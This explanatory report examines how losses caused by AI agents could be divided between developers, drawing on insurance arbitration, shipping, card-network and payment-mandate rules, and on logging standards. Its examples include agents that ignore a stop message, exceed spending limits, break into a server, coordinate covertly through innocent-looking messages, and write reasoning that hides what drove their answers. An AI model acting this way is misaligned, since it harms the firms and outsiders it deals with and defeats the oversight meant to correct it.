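The arbitrators are claims staff from other member companies, usually with at least three years' experience. They can't hear a case that involves their own employer, and each member has to hear as many cases as it files. The Arbitration Forums (2025) rules allow appeals over property damage of at least $10,000 and over settlements with outsiders of at least $100,000, but not over car damage of any amount. The appeal panel looks only at the original file.

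The system probably saves a lot of money, although the main estimate comes from Arbitration Forums itself. In Claims Journal's *Arbitration Resolved Record Number of Inter-Insurer Claims Disputes in 2011* (2012), its president said it saved more than $700 million a year in legal costs. That is about $1,350 for each of the nearly 520,000 disputes it resolved in 2011. Many of those disputes would presumably have settled without a lawsuit, so the true saving could be smaller.

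Legislators can also require insurers to arbitrate. Illinois's *Public Act 098-0864* makes arbitration between insurers compulsory for car damage claims below $2,500.

### Could AI developers use the same system?

The procedure for outsiders' claims would suit A and B well. The insurers must normally settle with the injured person before they arbitrate, and Arbitration Forums recommends that each pay an equal share for the time being. Paying isn't an admission of fault. A and B could each give the haulier $50,000 straight away and arbitrate fault afterwards. If the arbitrator then put B's fault at 75%, B would pay A $25,000.

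A lost $600,000 and B lost $200,000. Both losses exceed the insurers' $100,000 limit, so neither A nor B would have to arbitrate. A convention could set a higher limit, but its members might then want a proper right of appeal.

Neutral arbitrators would also be harder to find. With 5,100 members to draw from, insurers can easily find an arbitrator whose employer has no interest in the dispute. If a dozen AI developers signed a convention, every arbitrator from a member company would work for a competitor of both sides, so the developers would do better to hire outsiders.

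Each insurer sees a list of the other's evidence but generally can't open the documents, except, in car cases, those about the amount of damage. Developers might like that, because they could submit an agent's logs without showing them to a rival. But the rival's engineers would be most likely to notice that a log was incomplete or misleading.

The rule that members can't recover what they spend investigating a claim would also need to change. For insurers, investigating is routine office work, but after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, it may be one of the largest costs.

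### What if nobody can prove what happened?

Suppose two drivers collide at traffic lights, each says the light was green, and there are no witnesses. In Ontario, each driver is 50% at fault. In the United States, Arbitration Forums' *Guide for Arbitrators* (2026) forbids an equal split in this case, and the insurer making the claim gets nothing because it hasn't proved its case. An arbitrator can divide the fault equally only if the evidence shows that both drivers were equally to blame, for example because they reversed into each other from adjacent parking spaces.

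If neither A nor B could prove its claim and both claims failed, A would bear its own $600,000 loss and B its own $200,000 loss. If they instead split the combined $800,000 equally, each would bear $400,000. The rule for unproven cases therefore determines which of them bears $200,000 of the loss.

A small amount of evidence can decide a dispute. The guide describes two drivers who both reversed out of parking spaces, and who each say that they stopped and the other kept going. One insurer attaches a summary of its driver's statement, the other attaches nothing, and the insurer with the summary wins. A developer with even a basic log of its agent's messages would have a similar advantage over one without.

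### A table for damaged cargo

Shipowners' insurers combine a fixed table with a rule for unexplained losses when cargo arrives damaged, late or not at all. The cargo's owner often claims against the shipowner, who may think the charterer, the company that hired the ship, should pay instead. Standard hire contracts left unclear who was responsible, and shipowners and charterers used to spend a great deal on litigation over it.

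In 1970 the shipowners' mutual insurers, known as P&I clubs, drew up the Inter-Club Agreement to settle the question. *The Inter-Club New York produce exchange agreement*, a guide from the club West P&I, repeats a judge's description of the agreement as "rough and ready". The clubs recommend it to their members, but it binds an owner and a charterer only if their contract includes it. Two common versions of the standard contract already include it.

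The current version is the International Group of P&I Associations' *Inter-Club New York Produce Exchange Agreement 2011 (as amended July 2025)* (2025). Clause 8 divides claims as follows:

| Cause of the claim | Who pays | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| The ship was unseaworthy, or the crew made a mistake in navigating or managing it | Owner 100% | If the owner proves that cargo handling made the ship unseaworthy, the cargo-handling rule applies |
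| Loading, stowing, unloading or other cargo handling | Charterer 100% | 50% each if the contract makes the ship's master responsible for cargo handling; owner 100% if the charterer proves that unseaworthiness caused the problem |
| Missing cargo, or cargo carried past its port | 50% each | 100% to one side if there is "clear and irrefutable evidence" that the claim arose from theft, or from that side's act or neglect |
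| Anything else, including delay | 50% each | 100% to one side on the same standard of evidence, if the claim arose from its act or neglect |

"Clear and irrefutable" is a much higher standard than "more likely than not". An owner who is 70% sure that the charterer caused an unexplained loss still pays half. This removes most of the reward for hiring experts to raise that certainty from 50% to 70%.

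Parties have also disputed the meaning of "act". In a case that reached the English Court of Appeal in 2017, a charterer hadn't received payment for a cargo of soybeans, so it told the ship to wait outside the port. The ship waited for four months and the beans spoiled. The charterer was entitled to give that order, but it had to bear the whole claim because its act had caused the damage and the clause doesn't require wrongdoing.

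Under the same wording, a firm could have to pay for everything its agent set off, even if the agent had worked exactly as it should. The two agents that filled a warehouse between them both acted, so their firms would probably split the loss equally.

### Paying the outsider first

The Inter-Club Agreement applies only after someone has settled and paid the cargo owner's claim, so a shipowner can't collect half of the claim from the charterer and then refuse to pay the cargo owner. The shipowner also can't pass on a payment for a claim that no reasonable shipowner would have taken seriously.

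The July 2025 amendment dealt with an argument over the word "settled", which some people had read as covering only negotiated settlements, according to Kaye (2025) in *Inter-Club New York Produce Exchange Agreement 2011 (as amended July 2025)*, a notice to one club's members. The new text also covers court judgments and arbitration awards. A party can share the reasonable cost of defending a claim, even if the defence succeeds, but not the cost of pursuing the other party under the agreement.

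The party seeking a contribution must notify the other in writing within 24 months of the date when the cargo arrived or should have arrived, or within 36 months where certain national laws apply. A simple message is enough, and no lawsuit is needed. A party that misses the deadline loses its right to a contribution.

A cargo owner may also demand security, such as an insurer's guarantee, before the claim is decided. If the shipowner provides a $1 million guarantee, it can demand one for the same amount from the charterer, even when the ship was plainly unseaworthy and the owner will probably pay the whole claim. The charterer can ask for security in return.

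This could protect A against B's bankruptcy, one of the risks it faced at the start. If A guaranteed the haulier's $100,000, it could require B to provide an equal guarantee before anyone had examined the logs. If B later went bankrupt, A could recover B's share from B's guarantor.

### If a stop message decided everything

Suppose a table in A and B's convention assigns the whole loss to any firm whose agent keeps trading after it receives a valid stop message. B's agent did that, so B bears its own $200,000 loss, pays A $600,000 and covers the haulier's $100,000.

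| Rule | Firm A bears | Firm B bears |
|---|---|---|
| Own losses stay put, haulier's loss divided by fault | $625,000 | $275,000 |
| All losses divided by fault | $225,000 | $675,000 |
| Stop-message entry | $0 | $900,000 |

An arbitrator would need to establish only that the message was valid and that B's agent received it and accepted orders afterwards. With good records, that might take an afternoon. Nobody would have to work out why A's agent ordered so much, or whether B was 70% or 75% to blame.

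In exchange for that speed, B pays $225,000 more than its share of the fault warrants. A pays nothing, although its agent placed the orders and exceeded its own spending limit. B also pays for orders its agent accepted before the message arrived, which obeying the message couldn't have prevented.

A narrower entry would fix part of this. Suppose $300,000 of the losses came from orders placed before the message. If the firms split that amount equally and B bore the other $600,000, A would pay $150,000 and B $750,000. The arbitrator would also need to know when each order was placed, but each firm's share would differ from the division by fault by $75,000 instead of $225,000.

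The outcome also depends on which entries the table's drafters thought to include. Suppose the table had another entry that put the whole loss on any buyer whose agent exceeded its mandate. Both entries would then apply, one making A pay everything and the other making B pay everything. Under Ontario's rule for such conflicts, each firm would bear $450,000.

As with equal division at sea, errors like these matter less when incidents are small and frequent. The firms could use the table only for those incidents and send larger ones to an arbitrator.

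## How do payment networks assign losses?

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard assign many fraud losses by checking whether a bank or merchant used a particular security measure. The side that skipped it pays, and the network doesn't decide who was careless. Under a similar rule, B would bear A's $500,000 loss because B's agent accepted orders without checking them against A's spending limit.

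### How do banks and merchants join?

A card payment usually involves two banks. The issuer gave the cardholder the card, and the acquirer handles card payments for the merchant. According to Electronic Payments International, Visa's rules are a binding contract between Visa and each member. Visa describes its members as financial institutions. An ordinary shop has no contract with Visa, but its contract with its acquirer requires it to follow Visa's rules.

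A customer of a Brazilian bank can therefore buy shoes in Leeds even though that bank and the shop's bank have never dealt with each other. AI developers could copy this structure by signing a convention and requiring every operator that rents their models to accept its terms. That would cover thousands of small operators without each having to sign separately. But an English court might refuse to enforce terms that those operators had no say in.

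The acquirer also has to pay if the merchant can't. When an airline goes bankrupt, passengers who paid by card can often get their money back through their banks, and the airline's acquirer may have to cover the refunds. Acquirers therefore vet merchants and sometimes hold back part of a risky merchant's takings. A developer that had to cover its operators' debts would have a similar reason to vet them, though it might refuse to join a convention on those terms.

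### Why does the money move before anyone argues?

The issuer approves a card payment within seconds, so the merchant can send the goods without waiting to see whether the customer is satisfied. The banks usually settle within a few days. Most purchases cause no trouble, so investigating all of them to catch the few that do would be wasteful. If a customer complains later, the network can take the money back from the acquirer, which can take it from the merchant.

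Some newer payment systems have no way to do this. Coinbase's x402 protocol lets an agent pay a website in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an article by the American law firm FBT Gibbons, notes that these payments settle instantly and that neither side has a right to reverse them. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but most do so only at the request of a court or government agency.

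If A's agent had paid B this way, the convention would need to give A a direct claim against B, because nobody in the payment system could return the money.

### What happens in a chargeback?

A chargeback is a forced refund through the card network. Suppose a customer pays $400 online for a coffee machine that never arrives. Under Visa's rules, the dispute would go roughly like this:

1. **Complaint:** The customer tells the issuer, usually within 120 days of the expected delivery date.
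2. **Reason code:** The issuer picks the category that fits. Visa uses 13.1 for goods that never arrived, 13.3 for goods that weren't as described and 10.4 for fraud when nobody presented a physical card.
3. **Refund:** The network takes the $400 from the acquirer, which normally takes it from the merchant and adds a fee.
4. **Evidence:** The merchant can accept the loss or contest it. The acquirer generally has 30 days to send the merchant's evidence, which for code 13.1 would be proof of delivery.
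5. **Second round:** If the issuer still disagrees, it can challenge the evidence. The acquirer then has another chance to concede or reply.
6. **Ruling:** If neither side gives way, either can ask Visa to decide. The loser pays the disputed amount and fees that can reach several hundred dollars.

At that price, a $400 dispute is rarely worth taking to a ruling. The ruling binds the banks, but the customer and merchant may still have rights against each other in court.

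The reason code limits what the two sides argue about. A merchant accused of not delivering a coffee machine doesn't have to prove that the machine was of good quality. A convention for agents could have codes for orders above a signed limit, duplicate orders and ignored stop messages, each with a short list of the records needed to settle the dispute.

Some of the networks' evidence rules fit agents badly, however. A merchant can defeat some claims under code 10.4 by pointing to two older purchases that the customer never disputed and that share, for example, an internet address and an account with the disputed purchase. If thousands of customers shop through one company's agent, their orders may all come from its servers, so a matching address would be weak evidence of who was buying.

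A merchant with too many chargebacks also risks penalties or losing its ability to take cards, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Chargeflow, which sells chargeback software, says that disputes over agents' purchases count towards the networks' limits even if another company repays the merchant under a guarantee. AI developers could similarly track whose agents cause incidents, regardless of who pays for the losses.

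### Who pays when someone skips a security check?

Magnetic stripes are easy to copy, and chips are much harder. Until 2015, the issuer usually bore the loss when a thief used a counterfeit card in an American shop. In October of that year, the main networks introduced a "liability shift" for most shops:

| The real card | The shop's terminal | Who bears the counterfeit fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Has no chip | Any kind | Issuer |
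| Has a chip | Can't read chips | Acquirer, which usually passes it to the merchant |
| Has a chip | Reads the chip | Issuer |

Neither side has to prove negligence, because the payment record shows how the terminal read the card, and that is usually enough to assign the loss. A shop still waiting for its new terminals pays as much as one that refused to buy them. This is harsh on the first shop, but it makes the rule easy to apply.

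The last row covers the fraud that will still happen when both sides have done everything required. The networks leave that loss with the issuer. An AI convention that listed only the penalties for skipped checks would not establish who bears the loss when both firms had passed every check.

A similar rule applies online, where the merchant normally bears fraud losses. A merchant can ask the issuer to confirm the cardholder's identity through a system called 3-D Secure. If the issuer does so, it generally bears any fraud loss instead. The merchant remains responsible for other problems, such as an order that never arrives.

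FBT Gibbons explains why agents struggle with this check. The issuer's software analyses up to 150 pieces of data, including the customer's device and behaviour, and may approve a purchase without interrupting the customer. An agent working from a data centre has no typing rhythm and often looks suspicious, so the software asks for proof that a person is there. The agent can't supply a fingerprint or receive a code by text message, so the purchase fails. The industry designed the existing workarounds for other purposes, such as company purchasing.

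A convention should therefore only penalise firms for skipping checks that their agents could actually have completed.

American law has a related rule for business bank transfers. Goodwin explains that a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer, even if the customer never authorised it. So if A's agent had paid B by bank transfer, A probably couldn't recover the money from its own bank, whatever claim it had against B.

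### Why do British banks split the cost of scams?

A liability shift is less useful when the victim passes every security check and sends the money willingly. For example, a criminal might pose as a builder and persuade a homeowner to transfer £10,000 to the wrong account.

Since 7 October 2024, UK rules have required the victim's bank or payment firm to reimburse most such losses. It can then recover half from the firm that received the money. In this example, the homeowner gets £10,000 back and each firm bears £5,000, even if one had better fraud controls than the other.

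The Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote the rule, had planned a cap of £415,000 per claim but reduced it to £85,000 shortly before the start date. It expected the lower cap to cover more than 99% of cases. A victim who lost £100,000 would get back up to £85,000, and each firm would pay half of that.

The main limits are:

- The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities, but not larger companies.
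- It applies to transfers within the UK through two payment systems, Faster Payments and CHAPS. It doesn't cover card payments or transfers abroad.
- The victim's bank can deduct up to £100 and can refuse claims made more than 13 months after the last payment.
- A victim who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning, may get nothing. Neither this exception nor the £100 deduction applies to someone whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves.
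- Fraudulent claims don't qualify, and neither do ordinary disputes, such as one with a real builder who did poor work.

The bank normally has five working days to pay, although it can pause this period while it gathers information. The victim therefore doesn't have to wait for the two firms to settle with each other, or know which firm received the money.

A and B could pay the haulier in the same way. The weakness is that each firm bears only half the cost of its own mistakes. If a bank stops a £10,000 scam, it saves £5,000 and another bank saves the rest.

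The regulator wrote the rule for people who were deceived into paying. If a scammer tricked a homeowner's AI agent instead, the homeowner might not qualify.

### What do Visa and Mastercard require of agents?

Visa began to add rules for AI agents to its public rulebook in 2026. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates the new framework to 18 April. According to Goodwin, a company that lets users pay through agents must register with Visa, authenticate the user's instructions, enforce the user's limits and keep detailed records.

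Visa's rules also treat the cardholder as responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", according to TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*. The article adds that order confirmations must be available for 120 days, which matches the usual deadline for chargebacks. A confirmation shows what the agent bought, but not why the agent thought the user wanted it.

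FBT Gibbons found nothing about agents in Mastercard's public transaction rules as of April, so any question of liability has to be answered from rules written for people. Mastercard does have technical requirements for agents. *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, a Mastercard paper, describes a framework in which merchants verify an agent before letting it shop. The agent then pays with a token, a substitute card number that it can enter in an ordinary checkout form.

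Visa also issues tokens. Its *Security and Trust* says that Visa ties them to particular agents and labels agents' purchases so that banks can apply different risk checks. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reported in September that both networks were working with the payments company Ant International on a shared protocol for identifying agents.

Suresh notes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that no liability-shift rule exists for agents yet. She leads work on agent purchases at the payment processor Worldpay and campaigns on merchants' behalf, so she has an interest in the outcome. She considers fraud the easier part because the issuer generally bears the loss under existing rules if an agent authenticates properly and uses a valid token.

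Some card companies have set their own policies in the meantime. American Express has promised to cover mistaken purchases by registered agents, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. Suresh points out that this protects the cardholder but does not settle what the merchant might lose. JPMorgan Chase is instead blocking agents from shopping with card details that customers have given them, as PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reported in November.

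### How does a signed mandate work?

A merchant can check an agent's authority only if it can see what the user authorised. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to make this possible, and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy specific goods, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them. If the user is present, they approve the final purchase themselves.

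If the user is away, the process has more steps:

1. The user approves a set of limits, such as a maximum price, on a screen that doesn't rely on a language model. The resulting "open" mandate names the agent's digital key, so another agent can't use it.
2. The agent finds something to buy, and the merchant signs the details of the sale.
3. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that exact sale and sends both mandates to the merchant.
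4. The merchant checks the sale against every limit. It must do this with ordinary, predictable code, even if its selling agent runs on a language model.
5. The merchant accepts or rejects the mandate and sends a receipt.

An agent must not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. This is meant to stop the agent from using one permission for several purchases. AP2 also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. Both precautions might have limited the damage in the invented case, where A's agent placed orders all night.

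The mandates and receipts are also useful evidence in a dispute, because each contains a digital fingerprint of the document it refers to, so a later change to that document would cause a mismatch. Disputes over goods damaged in transit, or over a file that an agent deleted, would need other records.

The current version of AP2 leaves it to others to resolve disputes and decide who pays. An earlier version included a table of likely disputes, but only as a guide, because each payment network sets its own liability rules. In one dispute, the agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves the purchase anyway, which the signed mandate would show. In another, the agent buys something outside the user's limits without asking, and comparing the mandate with the sale would reveal the discrepancy.

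A convention could turn that comparison into a liability rule. If a seller accepts an order that breaks a limit it could have checked, the seller would bear the buyer's loss.

### What would B pay for skipping the check?

Suppose A and B have agreed to follow this rule and to divide outside losses by fault, and that B's agent could read A's limit.

| Loss | Firm A bears | Firm B bears |
|---|---|---|
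| A's loss on orders above the limit | $0 | $500,000 |
| A's loss on orders within the limit | $100,000 | $0 |
| B's own loss | $0 | $200,000 |
| The haulier's loss | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| Total | $125,000 | $775,000 |

B pays $100,000 more than it would if the firms divided the whole $900,000 by fault. In return, nobody needs to investigate A's or B's own losses. An arbitrator can allocate that $800,000 by comparing the orders with the mandate, although the haulier's $100,000 still requires a finding of fault.

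A's agent also ignored the limit, yet A pays nothing for those orders. A could therefore set strict limits and rely on sellers to enforce them. The convention could discourage this by requiring buying agents to check their own limits before ordering. If both agents skipped the check, the firms might split the $500,000 equally. A would then bear $375,000 in total, and B would bear $525,000.

The result also depends on what kind of limit A signed. B's agent can easily check a limit of $10,000 per order, but it can't check a monthly budget that A's agent is also spending with other sellers unless someone keeps a running total that B can see. A payment company might be better able to keep that total, because all the payments pass through it. It would be unfair to make B pay when A's agent exceeds a limit that B had no way to check.

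### What if the agent buys the wrong thing within its limits?

A's $100,000 loss on orders within the limit is harder to allocate. A had authorised spending on that scale but presumably didn't want so many goods. Card networks have the same problem with consumers.

Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight within every limit it was given. The passenger has a one-hour connection in which to clear customs and recheck their bags. The ticket is probably useless, but the agent followed its instructions and the airline sold what the agent ordered.

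In the United States, the passenger's rights depend partly on the type of card. Goodwin explains that a debit payment generally counts as authorised if the customer gave the agent their payment details, even if the agent went beyond what the customer intended. Credit card customers have broader rights to dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. If such a dispute succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss. A large merchant might use a contract to make the agent's provider cover the loss, but a small one probably can't.

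In *The chargeback form has no box for this*, TinyFish found no dispute reason code for agents in either network's public guides, and no standard way to submit a record of how an agent interpreted its instructions. TinyFish also says that a cardholder who denies making an online purchase still uses the existing fraud code. That code doesn't fit a purchase made by the cardholder's own agent.

There is no agreement on who should pay. At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). That rule wouldn't settle the flight example, in which the agent broke no explicit instruction.

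Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, suggests putting the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. In her example, an agent books a family holiday for the wrong weekend and accepts an offer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The agent's provider could probably have prevented the wrong dates most cheaply, and the airline the misunderstanding about the bags.

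Wagman also doubts that private standards will solve the problem, because every company would prefer someone else to pay. The chip rule is a partial counterexample, since the networks imposed it on thousands of banks and merchants with conflicting interests. But merchants had little choice if they wanted to keep accepting cards. No comparable body can impose rules on AI developers, so Wagman's doubt seems justified in their case.

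More detailed mandates would settle some cases in advance. A passenger could require at least two hours between flights, and A could have limited the number of units as well as the money. But no one can list everything that might go wrong. For business purchases, a sensible default would be to leave any loss the mandate doesn't settle with the buying agent's operator, because the operator chose the agent and wrote its instructions. A would then bear its $100,000 loss, as in the table above. An exception could make the seller pay if its agent had misled the buyer's.

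Most large purchasing mistakes don't surprise the industry. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, still requires a person to approve every purchase. Wagman expects that safeguard to disappear, because an agent that needs constant approval does little more than speed up checkout.

### Could someone insure each task in advance?

The Agentic Risk Standard is a proposal to set money aside before an agent starts work. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as complementing AP2, whose mandate establishes whether the agent may act, by determining who gets what if the job goes wrong. The team includes researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and two universities, and staff from two companies that work on agent payments.

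For a simple job, such as making slides, the customer puts the fee in escrow, an account that neither side can empty alone. An evaluator checks the slides against criteria both sides signed beforehand. The fee goes to the provider if the slides pass and back to the customer if they don't.

Escrow isn't enough when the agent also needs to handle the customer's money. In the paper's example, an agent charges $2 to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. An underwriter, acting as an insurer, assesses the risk and offers to cover the $10. The customer pays a premium of $0.20, and the provider deposits $1 as collateral.

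The agent receives the $10 only after that. If it loses the money in a way the policy covers, the provider can forfeit its collateral and the customer can file a claim. The underwriter pays the customer's loss up to an agreed limit. If the provider refuses to deposit collateral, the customer can cancel or go ahead without cover.

Every job moves through a fixed series of states, from request and negotiation to transaction, evaluation and closure. Each state permits only certain actions. Nobody can release the customer's money, for instance, before the required people or firms have signed. This makes the payment steps predictable, but the evaluator still has to judge whether the job went well. The useless plane ticket would pass if the criteria left out connection times.

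### What did the simulation find?

Hua and colleagues tested the standard on 5,000 simulated jobs. The sums at stake varied widely, with a median of about $55, and the average chance of failure was 15%. They chose these figures for the experiment and didn't base them on real agents.

The underwriter sets the collateral first. It estimates the chance of failure, p, and asks for a share c of the money at stake, M:

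c = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(p − m)))

Here m is the risk at which the provider must deposit half of M, and s controls how sharply the requirement rises around that point. The premium covers what the underwriter expects to lose after taking the collateral, plus a profit margin λ:

premium = p × (1 − c) × M × (1 + λ)

For a $100 job with a 15% chance of failure, where m is 0.2, s is 10 and λ is 0.2, the provider deposits about $38 and the customer pays about $11. If the job fails, the customer gets $100 back, including about $62 from the underwriter.

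The simulated customer buys cover only if it seems worth the price, based on an imperfect record of the provider's last 100 jobs. Providers are less willing to take part when the collateral is higher, and in this example about 60% would agree. If a provider refuses, the customer has a 50% chance of going ahead without cover.

The profit margin made a large difference:

| | No margin | 100% margin |
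|---|---|---|
| Jobs for which customers bought cover | 44.6% | 12.6% |
| Reduction in customers' average loss | 61% | 24% |

With no margin, the underwriter finished $1,412 in debt. Its best result, a gain of $9,431, came with a 60% margin. Hua and colleagues conclude that an underwriter needs a margin to survive. That is sensible, but the $1,412 debt is weak evidence for it. With accurate estimates and no margin, the formula makes the underwriter break even on average, so a small loss could be bad luck.

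Underestimating risk was much more dangerous. When the underwriter missed every sign of risk, cover was so cheap that customers bought it for 82% of jobs, and the underwriter lost $67,483. A convention that underprices risk could likewise have many happy members and still be close to collapse.

The 61% reduction in losses also overstates the benefit to customers because it leaves out the premiums they paid. If the underwriter charged no margin, premiums would on average equal its payouts, and customers as a group would gain only the collateral that failing providers gave up.

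The standard also reduced the failure rate by 12% to 23% in the experiment with different margins. For a separate experiment on estimation errors, the paper gives conflicting figures. It puts the highest reduction at about 19% but also mentions reductions of 40% to 42%.

These improvements came from risky jobs not going ahead. Each simulated provider had a fixed chance of failure, which the threat of losing collateral couldn't reduce. The simulation therefore provides no evidence on whether developers would build safer agents under such a rule.

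The standard would only partly suit A and B. B could deposit collateral before A's agent placed a large order, which would protect A if B went bankrupt. But only the customer can file a claim, so the standard would not compensate the haulier. An underwriter would also need to estimate how often the two firms' agents trigger errors in each other, and it could not learn that from either firm's record with other partners.

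## How can firms establish what their agents did?

The liability rule firms choose determines how much evidence they will need after an incident. A firm that bears its own losses can rely mostly on its accounts, but an arbitrator who divides a loss by fault may have to reconstruct a whole night of trading.

| Rule | What the arbitrator has to know | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Bear your own loss | Who suffered each loss, and whether a carve-out applies | Accounts and invoices |
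| Fixed table | Which listed type of event happened | Messages between the agents, with times |
| Skipped check | What the buyer's mandate allowed, and whether the seller's agent could read it | The mandate and the orders |
| Divide by fault | What each agent received and did, and how carefully each firm built, tested and supervised it | All of the above, plus internal logs, settings and test results |

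A carve-out can remove the advantage of the first rule. If A alleges that B was grossly negligent, the arbitrator will need almost as much evidence as under a fault rule.

Both firms have copies of the messages that their agents exchanged, so each can check the other's version. But only an agent's own firm has its internal logs, and that firm may lose money if they are disclosed.

### Which firm was behind the agent?

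Many agents log in with a person's password or digital key. The OpenID Foundation (2026), an industry body that sets login standards, warned the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that when this happens, investigators can't tell from the logs whether the person or the agent acted. *Back to the Future* (NIST, August 2026) recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, linked to the user or system that operates it. The convention's public register could then list which signatory is responsible for each identifier.

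A register only helps with agents that identify themselves. An agent that breaks into a server has no reason to present its credentials, so Hugging Face probably couldn't have used a register to find out whose agent had got in. For such cases, the convention could require every signatory to search its own records within a day of another signatory reporting an intrusion.

### How can two firms keep one record?

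Suppose A's agent signs each order with its digital key, and B's agent replies with a signed receipt that contains a digital fingerprint of the order. Then A can't plausibly deny sending the order, and B can't deny receiving it. If each new record also contains the fingerprint of the previous one, nobody can remove an entry from the middle of the log without detection.

Payment mandates and receipts already provide some evidence of what agents did when making purchases. A convention would need similar records for file changes, stop messages and anything else that one firm's agent hands to another's.

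The firms' clocks also have to be synchronized. Suppose B's agent accepts a $5,000 order every 20 seconds, but its clock is two minutes slow. Six orders accepted after the stop message, worth $30,000 in total, would appear to predate the message. European rules require high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of standard time, though most purchasing agents wouldn't need that precision. Fingerprints can also establish the sequence of events. If B's agent accepts an order in a record that contains the stop message's fingerprint, it must have received the message before accepting the order, whatever its clock showed.

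### What else should the firms preserve?

Investigators may also need the agent itself to determine fault. Developers replace models often, and an operator can change an agent's instructions in minutes, so the version that ignored the stop message may be gone by the time the investigation starts.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes short-lived identities linked to the signature of an agent's current code and model. The system would recheck the identity at every critical operation, so firms could tell from the logs which version acted.

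Someone has to keep the version of the agent that was involved in the incident. An operator can save its own instructions, tools and permission settings, but if it rents a model, usually only the developer can preserve the model. A convention between developers could require each to keep retired models until the deadline for claims has passed.

The firm most likely to be liable often controls the main evidence. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a paper on liability for agents, identifies this conflict of interest. A neutral organisation could reduce the problem without reading anyone's logs. Each firm would send it a fingerprint of its logs every hour, and if a firm later produced an edited log, its fingerprint wouldn't match the one the organisation held. This wouldn't expose a log that was false from the start. A firm could also delete its logs, so the convention would need a penalty for missing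 records.

### What do today's standards provide?

NIST is still deciding what its work on agent identity should cover. In a February draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), it asked the public how agents could log their actions "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In October, NIST published a post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

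In mid-November, NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) still listed the work as open for comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is short for "super intelligence"). The centre plans to produce a practical guide, which would be voluntary for firms.

The project also starts with agents inside a single organisation. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, but B is dealing with one when a stranger's agent starts placing orders.

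The main agent protocols, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, did not require firms to keep a shared, signed history of what their agents did. Booth and colleagues explain that the Model Context Protocol relies on existing standards for logins and permissions. These control which tools an agent can use, but they don't create a record that two firms both sign. In its 2025 versions, the protocol let a tool send log messages to the agent's software, mainly to help with debugging. Agent2Agent's documentation recommended logging task identifiers so that engineers could trace a job.

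Some of the missing parts are in development. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a draft specification for passing a record of permissions along a chain of people and agents. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, names eight organisations working on AI standards, along with various industry groups. She focuses on two of them and finds less duplication than one might expect. The signatories would probably have to choose a set of these standards and require members to use them.

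### Why might complete records not settle fault?

Complete logs would show how the two agents filled a warehouse with unwanted stock, but not that either had malfunctioned. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents could coordinate through messages that look innocent, so an investigator might miss the coordination even after reading every log. The paper deliberately looks ahead to threats that aren't yet common. Still, a convention should have a default for losses without fault, such as an equal split.

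Rerunning the agent may not help much either. With ordinary software, an engineer can often reproduce an error by repeating the input. But a language model can behave differently when given the same prompt twice, as Gabison and Xian (2025) note in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. They cite research from 2023, but models still commonly generate text partly at random. So a single rerun in which B's agent obeyed the stop message would prove very little.

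A thousand reruns would be more useful. If the preserved agent ignored the message in 300 of them, B should probably have found the problem in testing. If it ignored the message only once, B could more reasonably argue that its tests might have missed the problem. However, the investigators would have to simulate A's agent and the orders already in progress, and the firms could dispute whether the simulation was realistic.

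The agent's written reasoning is doubtful evidence too, as Alice's case showed. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are old, and quiz questions are very different from trading, but an arbitrator should check an agent's explanation against what the agent did.

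### Can software find the agent at fault?

Reading the logs by hand is slow, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from the logs of 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, human experts named the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. A mistake was decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualified, the experts chose the earliest.

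Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labeling the failures, or just under half an hour per failure. Each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels before they discussed them and agreed on an answer.

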